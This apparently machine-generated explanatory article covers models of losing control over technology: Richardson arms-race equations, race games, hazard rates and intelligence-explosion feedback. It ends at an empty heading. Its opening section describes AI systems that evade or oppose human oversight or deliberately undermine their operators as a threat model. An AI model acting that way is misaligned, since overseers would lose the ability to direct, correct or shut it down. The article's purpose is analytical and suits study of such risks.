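# Loss of control over advanced technology: how technology races and runaway feedback are modelled

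## What losing control of a technology means and which model fits

Loss of control over a technology means that the people responsible for it can no longer stop its development, steer it, or keep the working product to its task. Writers have raised this worry about industrial machinery, armaments and nuclear weapons, and most of the current literature concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Models of the problem are small sets of equations or rules that trace how one quantity drives another. They describe a runaway dynamic, in which the results of development push it forward faster than the people responsible can steer or stop it. The push often comes from a technology race, in which arriving first or staying ahead is worth more than arriving later.

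### Three senses of lost control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews definitions of loss of control in the AI literature and finds that they differ too much to give policymakers one they could use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to most writers discussing the loss of control without first defining control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control always belongs to somebody, so a government may have lost it while a company still has it. Control also has different levels, so an engineer who cannot predict a program's next output may still be able to switch the program off.

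For a technology still under development, three situations need keeping apart.

Perhaps no single actor can stop the development. Each firm or state could end its own work, but the others would carry on. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes his position roughly this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: a developer that abstains deprives people of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

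Supervisors may also be unable to set a technology's pace or direction, even with only one developer and no rivals. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. This loop can fail even when everyone in it does their job, because the indicators lag or the right intervention comes at the wrong time. Amodei's remedy for this problem is pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than possible so that safety work or institutions can keep up.

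Finally, the technology itself may act against its operators. Official definitions of loss of control for AI are closest to this sense. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, makes a similar distinction, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Passive loss occurs when people hand important decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure or out of trust, and active loss occurs when the systems evade or oppose human oversight. The two kinds call for different responses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives the example of many automated systems that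 compete for resources so quickly that they exhaust an energy supply or a market's ready cash before anyone can intervene. None of these systems is trying to escape, and the proposed response is something like a circuit breaker. A system that deliberately undermines its operators calls for measures that escalate as it resists.

Models of races and runaway feedback mainly cover developments that no single actor can stop or that supervisors cannot keep up with. They treat a technology that acts against its operators as a possible disaster, with a probability that depends on how fast and how carefully people built it. Studying how such a disaster would unfold inside the machine requires other methods.

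### The dispute over autonomous technology

An older body of writing holds that technology as a whole has escaped human direction and follows a logic of its own. Its best-known author, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, wrote about "technique", meaning every rational method that aims at the greatest efficiency in any field, so the term covers offices and schools as well as machines. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, give three reasons for calling technique autonomous. Societies rarely withdraw a technology, each advance prepares the next, and technology creates problems that seem to need more technology. For example, power stations caused acid rain, and engineers responded with smokestack scrubbers. Ellul's claim was about the overall tendency of technique, and he did not deny that a law or a campaign can change a particular product.

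In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) used the title phrase as a label for every view on which technology is out of human control. He admitted that the idea looks bizarre at first, and asked why so many sober people held it. Winner cites the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who thought that technical civilisation had gone far beyond any human control. Heisenberg's explanation amounts to a race and requires no mysterious force: nations that took up science and engineering became dominant, so nations with no inclination towards them had to follow.

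Critics reply that people, firms and states shape technology. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, partly accept that technology changes society. The historian Lynn White credited the stirrup with bringing about feudalism, because it let armoured riders fight from the saddle and only a class of landed warriors could afford to fight this way. Yet the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, so other conditions must also have mattered. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the belief that technology changes by itself. They also think this belief does harm, because people who hold it ask how to adapt to a technology and forget to ask how to shape it.

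The bicycle is the critics' standard example. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) uses it to argue that different social groups give an artefact different meanings until one version wins acceptance. According to the summary in *The Social Construction*, Dunlop introduced the air tyre to reduce vibration. Few people liked it, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration, but they accepted the tyre when it proved faster. The example shows a group of users deciding whether a design succeeds, though a reader of Ellul might point out that the more efficient tyre won.

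The reply also has a political version. Winner quotes the economist Seymour Melman on the idea that weapons have captured their makers: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an answer to Amodei, Karpf (2026) writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

Hanks and Hanks describe a case that both camps can cite. Firearms undermined the samurai order, and Japan's rulers succeeded in suppressing them for as long as the country stayed isolated. In the nineteenth century, when foreign powers looked threatening, Japan went back to making guns. A society had reversed a technology, then gave up the reversal once it faced armed rivals. Guns had improved in the meantime, and a single case proves little. Still, a model can express the difference between the two periods, which is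 that going without guns had become dangerous.

Modellers cannot measure whether technology is "really" autonomous, but they can write down what a developer gains or loses by stopping alone and how strongly one advance brings on the next, and with luck they can estimate both. If every developer would lose by stopping alone, the development will look autonomous to each of them, although somebody decides every step. Ellul's ratchet is then the claim that the feedback is strong and hard to weaken, and the critics' reply is the claim that law and agreement can change the incentives. Evidence can bear on both claims. But a model that takes people's wants as given cannot represent Ellul's fear that efficiency would crowd out other values. Winner thought that much quantitative research on technological change amounted to skilled measurement with little understanding.

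### The basic concepts in small numbers

A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which a change returns to strengthen or weaken itself. Suppose one country adds 1,000 guns and its rival responds by adding half as many, 500. The first country then adds 250, the rival adds 125, and so on. This is positive feedback because each purchase prompts another, but the purchases shrink and add up to only 2,000 guns. Now suppose each side adds 20 percent more guns than the other just added. The steps become 1,000, 1,200, 1,440 and 1,728, and the total grows without limit. Positive feedback is therefore not enough for a runaway dynamic, which in this example requires each side to match the other's additions at least one for one. Negative feedback works against the original change, as when a regulator removes half of any excess each month, reducing an excess of 100 to 50 and then to 25.

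Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period. At 10 percent a month, 100 becomes 110 after one month, 121 after two, and about 314 after a year. The quantity doubles about every seven months for as long as the rate holds. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If 1 percent more researchers produce 0.5 percent more results, the elasticity of results with respect to researchers is 0.5. For large changes, the elasticity acts as an exponent, so doubling the researchers multiplies the results by 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.41, which is a 41 percent increase. With an elasticity of 1, the results would double. Because elasticities have no units, modellers are tempted to apply a value from one industry to another, so it helps to check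 where a value came from.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a simple race, two developers each choose to go fast or slowly. If both go slowly, each earns 3. If only one goes fast, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both go fast, each earns 2. Going fast pays better whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both go fast. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though each would earn more if both went slowly. If a tax on the leader cuts the 4 to 2.5, both going slowly also becomes an equilibrium. Both going fast remains one, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

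An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Suppose a developer gains $5 million by releasing a product a month early, but the haste adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident. The accident would cost $1 billion, of which the developer would bear $100 million. The developer's own expected loss is 1 percent of that, or $1 million, so it releases early. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $10 million, twice the gain. The $9 million that falls on others is a hazard externality, the part of the danger from its own speed that a developer ignores because others bear it.

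The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At 1 percent a month, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99 for one month and 0.99¹², or about 0.89, for twelve, so the chance of disaster within a year is about 11 percent. In general, with a hazard *h* per period over *n* periods, the chance of disaster is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The total risk depends heavily on duration. The same 1 percent a month gives about a 70 percent chance of disaster over ten years, while 5 percent a month for two months gives just under 10 percent.

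The rate *h* can also vary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he objects to picturing AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. A model can represent this by letting *h* rise with speed and fall with safety work.

### Choosing a model

One way to choose a model is to ask which of four hypothetical changes would most alter the course of events: the rival disappears, staff and computing power stop growing, the developer has to pay for all the damage it might cause, or supervisors learn of every change the same day. The answer indicates which model to start with.

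| Model | Question it answers | Quantity to track | Sign that it is the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation between rivals | Do the rivals' answers to each other die out or grow? | How much one side adds for each unit the other side adds | A side keeps building at the same rate after its rival stops |
| Self-accelerating technology | Does development keep speeding up when no outside input grows? | The elasticity of further progress with respect to the level already reached | Progress follows spending and staff, whatever the technology can do |
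| Speed traded against safety | How much safety do developers give up to be first? | The hazard rate at each speed, and the share of the damage that the developer bears | Safety work costs no time, or developers skip it even without a rival |
| Late oversight | Can supervisors respond before the technology has moved on? | The oversight delay, from a change in the technology to an effective response, against the technology's doubling time | Supervisors know in time and have the means, but choose not to act |

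Escalation models derive from Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a similar structure to a contest between attack and defence, with one equation for each side's capability and a boundary between containment and runaway. The starting point of each side can therefore matter as much as how the sides behave. Models of a technology that improves itself build on the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion".

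Models of escalation and models of the trade-off between speed and safety both involve rivals, so they are easy to confuse. In an escalation model, the rival's stock of weapons or capability is itself the provocation. In a model of speed and safety, developers want a prize, and the danger comes from the safety measures they skip to get it sooner. In the ordinary economics of research races, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rivals'. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds a risk that the most advanced technology causes a disaster for everybody, and so has to explain how far firms advance that technology before they stop. A static model, in which developers choose their level of safety once, cannot show whether rivals who observe each other might coordinate over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a lag between developing capabilities and deploying them.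 A firm's internal capabilities bring profit and risk only after deployment, and rivals cannot observe them until then.

The Collingridge dilemma is the classic statement of the problem of late oversight, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. The obvious quantity to watch is the gap between what the technology can do and what supervisors can handle. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it as AI capability minus the capacity to control it, so it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure, that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and that a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start. To use the gap for more than illustration, a modeller has to specify a particular danger and a particular response, then compare how long each takes.

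## Modelling escalation between two rivals

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist and Quaker best known for his work on weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race is still the usual starting point for work on escalation. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares its place in the field to that of supply and demand curves in economics. It consists of two equations:

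dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here *x* and *y* are the armament levels of two countries, and dx/dt is the rate at which *x* changes. The term ky is the reaction to the rival. If *k* is 0.2 a year, every unit of arms the rival holds adds 0.2 units a year to the first country's build-up. The term −αx represents what Richardson called fatigue and expense, the burden that slows a country's build-up more as its own armaments grow. The last term, *g*, is a grievance, meaning whatever makes the country arm regardless of what the rival holds. It is negative when the country is content. The letters *l*, β and *h* are the second country's equivalents of *k*, α and *g*, so *h* here is a grievance, not a hazard rate.

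Disarmament alone does not last in this model. If both countries scrap all their arms but keep their grievances, then dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, and both start to rearm. If only the second country disarms, the first country's arms push the second to rearm unless its goodwill is strong enough to offset that pressure.

### The balance point and whether it holds

At a balance point neither side's arms change, so both right-hand sides equal zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/α and the second gives y = (lx + h)/β. Putting one into the other yields

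x₀ = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl) and y₀ = (lg + αh)/(αβ − kl).

Suppose α = β = 0.5, k = l = 0.25 and g = h = 10. Both sides settle at 40. At that level, fear of the rival adds 10 a year and the grievance adds another 10, while the burden takes off 20.

Whether a balance survives a disturbance depends on how much further arming one extra unit of arms causes. If the second country permanently adds one unit, the first ends up adding k/α units, because at that point the extra burden cancels the extra fear. The second country then adds l/β units for each of those, so its original unit leads it to add another kl/(αβ) units, or a quarter of a unit in the example. As in the earlier example of the guns, escalation dies out only if this number is below 1, which is the condition αβ > kl.

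The formal version uses distances from the balance point, X = x − x₀ and Y = y − y₀. The grievance terms cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. The solutions are sums of terms of the form e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0. Both roots are real, with sum −(α + β) and product αβ − kl. If αβ > kl, both roots are negative, so every disturbance fades. If αβ < kl, one root is positive and arms levels run away from the balance point.

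That condition does not depend on hostility, so two countries that are content with each other can still escalate. If α and β stay at 0.5, *k* and *l* rise to 0.6, and both grievances are −10, the balance point is 100 for each side, and it is unstable. If each side holds 90, each cuts 1 unit in the first year and continues to disarm. If each holds 110, fear adds 66, the burden takes off 55 and contentment takes off 10, so each side adds 1 unit in the first year, and the additions then grow by about 10 percent a year. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on the model, cites Richardson's view that people often blame aggressive intentions (a large *g* in the model) for what is really defensiveness (a large *k*).

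Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes it as a problem in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also threaten every other country with a coast or colonies. Jervis argues that how sharply states react depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Where defence is cheaper, a state can restore its security by adding fewer arms than its rival did, the rival then adds fewer still, and arms levels stabilise. This corresponds to low values of *k* and *l* in Richardson's equations.

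Before 1914 most decision makers thought that attack had the advantage, and defence budgets reacted sharply to increases on the other side. Jervis is not surprised that Richardson's theory fits those years. The decision makers were wrong about attack, as became clear when trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. A reaction coefficient can therefore depend on a mistaken belief, and it could change even if neither side's aims do.

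Whether the model allows a runaway race also depends on the form of the reaction. Richardson tried a version in which each country responds to the gap between the two arsenals, with K(y − x) in place of ky and L(x − y) in place of lx. The stability condition becomes (α + K)(β + L) > KL, which always holds, so modelling the reaction purely as catching up rules out a runaway race before any data are considered. Since arms races do occur, Richardson concluded that rivalry of this kind could not be an adequate description, though he was sure it had some effect.

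### The budgets of 1909–1913

Richardson tested his equations on the two alliances that went to war in 1914, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* lists their defence budgets, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
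| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

He first had to deal with an oddity. When the balance is unstable and both sides have grievances, the balance point is negative, and no country can own fewer than zero guns. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938), a note in the journal *Nature*, Richardson therefore redefined *x* as "threats minus co-operation". The threats were the budgets, U and V. For co-operation he used trade between the alliances, U₀ and V₀, which he took to be constant. Since the alliances were similar in size, he also assumed that k = l and α = β. Adding the two equations then gives

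d(U + V)/dt = (k − α)(U + V − C),

where C stands for U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − α). A plot of the yearly change in the total against its level should be a straight line with slope k − α that crosses zero at C.

From 1909 to 1910 the total rose by 5.6 million, and the midpoint of the two years' totals was 202.0 million. The next three yearly rises were 10.1 million at a midpoint of 209.85 million, 23.8 at 226.8 and 50.3 at 263.85. The best straight line through these four points has a slope of about 0.73 a year and crosses zero near 195 million. The total's excess over 195 million also more than doubled every year, from 4.2 million to 9.8, 19.9, 43.7 and 94.0 million.

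In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), Richardson was "incredulous about the marvelously good fit" and thought it showed that foreign politics then had "a rather machine-like quality". He put the crossing at £194 million and interpreted it as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, and so the race began. Taken literally, this means budgets about 3 percent smaller would have sent both alliances towards disarmament. That is hard to believe, and it depends on extending the line below the lowest data point.

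### What else fits the line

If neither alliance took any notice of the other, *k* and *l* would be zero. Each budget could instead drive its own growth, because the arms firms and ministries it funds use their influence to get more money. In the equation for *x*, −αx then becomes +mx, where *m* is this internal momentum, and the equation for *y* changes in the same way. Adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = m(x + y) + g + h, which is again a straight line, and *m* = 0.73 fits the four points exactly as well as Richardson's reaction model did. Smith calls this an identification problem, since quite different models give the same predictions. Two countries that were both responding to a third could also produce the curve.

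Subtracting the equations gives a sharper test than adding them. With Richardson's assumptions,

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + α)(x − y) + (g − h),

so the gap between the alliances should approach a fixed value in ever smaller steps. On the figures above, France and Russia outspent Germany and Austria-Hungary by 31.4, 34.0, 40.7, 51.3 and 44.4 million. The steps grew for three years and then reversed. Internal momentum would produce a gap that widens faster and faster, as it did up to 1912. The jump in Germany's budget in 1913, which made up more than half of that year's total increase, looks more like an answer to rivals. Five yearly figures cannot settle the matter, and a defender of the model could give the alliances different coefficients, though the simple addition behind the straight line would then no longer work. The total looks machine-like partly because it hides what each side did.

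It is also unclear what the model's variables measure. In physics Richardson knew what his symbols stood for, but Smith points out that in the arms model *x* could be spending, warships, warheads or even hostility. The coefficient α could be fatigue, the speed at which a country adjusts towards a level it wants, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equation would look the same in each case. *The Richardson theory of 'arms races'* (2009) lists deciding what the theory refers to as the first difficulty, because Richardson seems to begin with stocks of weapons and the rate at which states add to them, but in the 1909–1913 test *x* is a yearly budget. If a country spent the same large sum every year, *x* would stay constant while its arsenal grew.

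Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not believe that statesmen always behaved this way. This is a reasonable purpose for a model, but it makes failure hard to define, since a bad fit may only mean that leaders deliberated before acting.

### Later tests

Economists have since fitted such equations to many pairs of countries to test whether one side's arms help predict the other's, after accounting for the other's own past arms. According to Smith, most surveys, including Dunne and Smith's *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), find only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. Even for the Cold War race between the superpowers, the results are ambiguous and depend on how the researcher sets up the equation. Repeated studies of Greece and Turkey have found no clear arms race.

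India and Pakistan were the best case of an action-reaction arms race, with a fairly stable pattern in their military spending, measured in constant dollars, between 1962 and 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Such structural changes make forecasting difficult, because coefficients estimated from 35 years of data no longer fit when the weapons changed. Even the earlier pattern is open to dispute. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, note that the apparent race disappeared in an alternative analysis by Oren, which was based on the level of hostility between the two countries.

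Dunne and his co-authors studied how countries reacted to each other's spending, using data from 136 countries between 1988 and 2003. Spending by a country's rivals had a small effect on its own spending that they could not distinguish from zero. The combined spending of all the countries that matter to its security, mostly neighbours and regional powers, had a clear positive effect. One explanation they suggest is emulation, in which governments want the equipment their neighbours have whether or not they feel threatened.

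In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues tested a psychological reading of the model, in which *x* and *y* measure hostility. They used daily scores of hostile and friendly acts by Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1995 to 2003, which include their war of 1998–2000. In any version of the model, a country's accumulated hostility should help predict its own next steps, because the αx term pulls hostility back towards normal. They found no such link, which counts against using the equations for hostility in general, though they accept that the result does not necessarily apply to actual arms races.

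### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson's equations do not include a decision to attack. He took unlimited growth in arms as a sign of coming war, but the equations are equally consistent with bankruptcy. He also found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

The statistical debate began in earnest in 1979, when Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes with an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 without one. Critics objected that nobody could reproduce his index of arms races and that most of his cases came from the two world wars, which he had split into many pairs of countries. Paul Diehl redid the count in 1983 and found that 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race led to war, compared with 9 of 73 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried several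 measures and sets of disputes and found a positive and significant link with all of them. In one of her comparisons, 26 percent of disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 8 percent of the others.

Disputes between countries in an arms race seem more likely to end in war than other disputes, although most do not. The race may not be the cause, because countries that expect to fight have an obvious reason to arm first. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) ask whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious.

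Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, use data on 161 countries over 75 years and find no rise in conflict in the first few years after a military build-up. Ten years after a 12 percent increase in spending, conflict is about 2 percent less likely. This gives reason to doubt that escalation is a direct measure of danger. It does not contradict Sample, because most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars, and one country's spending is not the same as two rivals arming against each other. Among pairs of states, joint spending had no significant effect on direct conflict between the two.

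### Choices in building the model

Military spending is the usual measure because it is fairly easy to track and compare over time, as Carnegie Endowment (2012) remarks when discussing missile tests in India and Pakistan. But spending is an input, and two countries may get very different forces for the same money. Results can also change with the exchange rate used to compare budgets. If the modeller uses logarithms of spending, the reaction coefficient becomes an elasticity, which is easier to interpret than Richardson's *k*. The modeller may also need to measure what each side believed its rival had, since such beliefs can be wrong, as in the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

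Stability also depends on the number of rivals. If three countries each have α = 0.5 and a reaction of 0.3 to each of the others, any two alone would be stable, because 0.5 exceeds 0.3. With all three, each country's combined reaction to the other two is 0.6, which exceeds 0.5, so arms escalate.

Time lags can also upset a balance. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) delay every response by a time τ to allow for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building. Even when αβ > kl, the balance becomes unstable once τ passes a threshold, and arms then swing up and down by growing amounts. For two identical countries the threshold is π/(2(α + k)), or about 2.1 years in the first numerical example above. An earlier analysis by Hill had put it three times too high. The overshooting occurs because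 Faria and Martynyuk also delay each country's response to its own burden. If only the reaction to the rival is late, αβ > kl keeps the balance stable at any delay.

When fitting data, the modeller should base the lag on how long the actors need to respond, and fix it before estimating the equation. Last year's arms nearly always strongly predict this year's, so if a country takes three years to respond to its rival and the equation allows for one, the reaction may not appear in the results or may be mistaken for internal momentum. Trying many lags and measures until one works doesn't solve the problem, because Richardson's theory is loose enough for almost any result to count as support.

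Rising curves for two rivals cannot show whether each side is reacting to the other or continuing under its own momentum. The best evidence is an event that changes one side's programme for internal reasons, such as a change of government or a budget crisis, because the modeller can then check whether the other side responds. Documents help if they state an explicit rule, such as Britain's policy before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Game-theoretic models of races, which derive each side's behaviour from its goals, need the same evidence.

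*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a belief now common in the United States that the country is already racing China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The paper finds that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to get there first. If that is right, American development may be driven more by competition among American firms and by what Americans believe about China. Fitting a Richardson model to the two countries' total spending could then indicate a Chinese reaction where there was none.

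## Modelling a technology that speeds up its own development

Richardson's equations require two sides, but a single developer with no rival can still face runaway growth if its technology helps to build the next version of itself. I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument implicitly requires this process to repeat, with each machine building a successor that is even better at building successors.

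Good's argument gives a reason to expect further improvements, but not large ones. The gains could shrink each time and add up to a limited total, like the gun purchases in the first example of feedback. Whether the process explodes therefore depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### Three kinds of growth

Most models of this feedback start from the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is the level of the technology and *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent *r* is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to *A*. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). As *A* rises, this growth rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* equals 1 and rises if *r* is above 1.

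If *A* starts at 1 and *k* = 1, the solutions are *A* = (1 + *t*/2)² for *r* = 0.5, *A* = e^*t* for *r* = 1, and *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)² for *r* = 1.5.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units of time and each later doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

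Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real technology to reach infinity. Something the equation leaves out must change the growth before the date in the formula. The equation can still be useful if it describes a large part of the growth, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish that will eventually fill up.

When *r* is near 1, small differences in it matter a great deal but are hard to see early on. At time 2, *A* is 6.2 if *r* = 0.9 and 9.3 if *r* = 1.1, yet *A* reaches infinity at time 10 in the second case and never does in the first. Since measures of AI capability are rough, an estimate of *r* close to 1 gives little guidance about which kind of growth to expect.

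### From human researchers to automated ones

To find out what *r* depends on, modellers usually turn to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents crowding, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by 68 percent rather than 100 percent. The exponent β (no relation to Richardson's β) is positive and represents how ideas get harder to find.

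With a fixed number of researchers, *r* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows down. For percentage growth to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *L*. If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, and the research workforce grows 4 percent a year, the technology grows 6 percent a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fit this pattern, with steady progress requiring ever more research effort.

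Now suppose that AI systems do the research. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that each unit of computing power yields, and let *C* stand for computing power. The labour available is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays constant, this is again the equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.25. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.68 after allowing for crowding. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the rate by 1.41, so overall it rises by 19 percent. If the two values are swapped, *r* is 0.75 and the percentage growth rate falls over time.

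Many papers use *r* for the ratio λ/β instead, which is 1.5 in this example rather than 1.25. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, but a reader comparing figures from different papers has to check which version each paper reports.

This derivation assumes that AI systems can do all of the research and that only labour limits it. Ord also points out that it describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, with more and more copies of equally able researchers, rather than of intelligence. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That bound depends on the other assumptions, and progress could be slower than the equation implies if research also needs experiments that can't be sped up.

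### Multiplying and adding elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule that does not depend on Jones's exact equation. The modeller draws each quantity as a point, with an arrow to everything it affects, and writes an elasticity on each arrow. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of the loops sum to more than 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, so growth keeps speeding up even without added outside inputs such as staff or computing power.

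The baseline model has two loops. Software efficiency affects its own rate of improvement directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. It also makes AI systems more capable, so they contribute more to research. Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5, a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI systems 0.8 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 percent. The loop through capabilities then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.7 percent instead, the total is 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06, which is above 1, and growth accelerates.

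The formula for automated researchers is a special case. The direct loop contributes 1 − β, and the loop through labour contributes λ, because 1 percent more efficiency gives 1 percent more labour, which speeds up progress by λ percent. The two contributions again add up to 1 + λ − β.

Good was therefore too confident when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can do every part of AI research still produces no explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Acceleration can also start before AI can do everything, if the feedback loops are strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the strength of today's loops is below 1 but rising.

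Money can create further feedback loops. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Computing power is then no longer an outside input. It and efficiency both grow and affect each other, so adding up the loops from efficiency back to itself is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues give an adjusted condition for this case. In the example with a total of 0.9, the loop through capabilities counts as 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which is below 1, as before. If 1 percent more capability raises revenue by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 percent, the loop through revenue adds 0.25. The total is 1.05, so growth accelerates, although neither loop would be enough alone. It would accelerate more slowly than with a software loop, because someone has to build the chips and data centres.

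### What can stop the loop

The rule applies to the elasticities at a particular time, and these can fall as the technology advances. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends this way a "growth spurt".

One cause of a slowdown is a bottleneck, an input that the others cannot replace. Automated researchers may have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, or run out of good training data. They may also lack the judgement to choose good problems, so human staff remain necessary. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI helps to improve only one of them. At first, a 1 percent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once the process is ten times as efficient, it uses 5 units out of 55, and a further 1 percent improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 percent. Even if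 the process needed no computing power at all, training would still take the other 50 units.

A low ceiling has a similar effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Ord lists ceilings for the technology as a whole, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Any of these may be well below the limits of intelligence itself, so an explosion could occur and still end at a modest level.

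Gains may also be narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software, and AI may improve at these much faster than at anything else, because software is easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues think that such an acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. Economic output might hardly change, so anyone looking for the acceleration in economic statistics could miss it.

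### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

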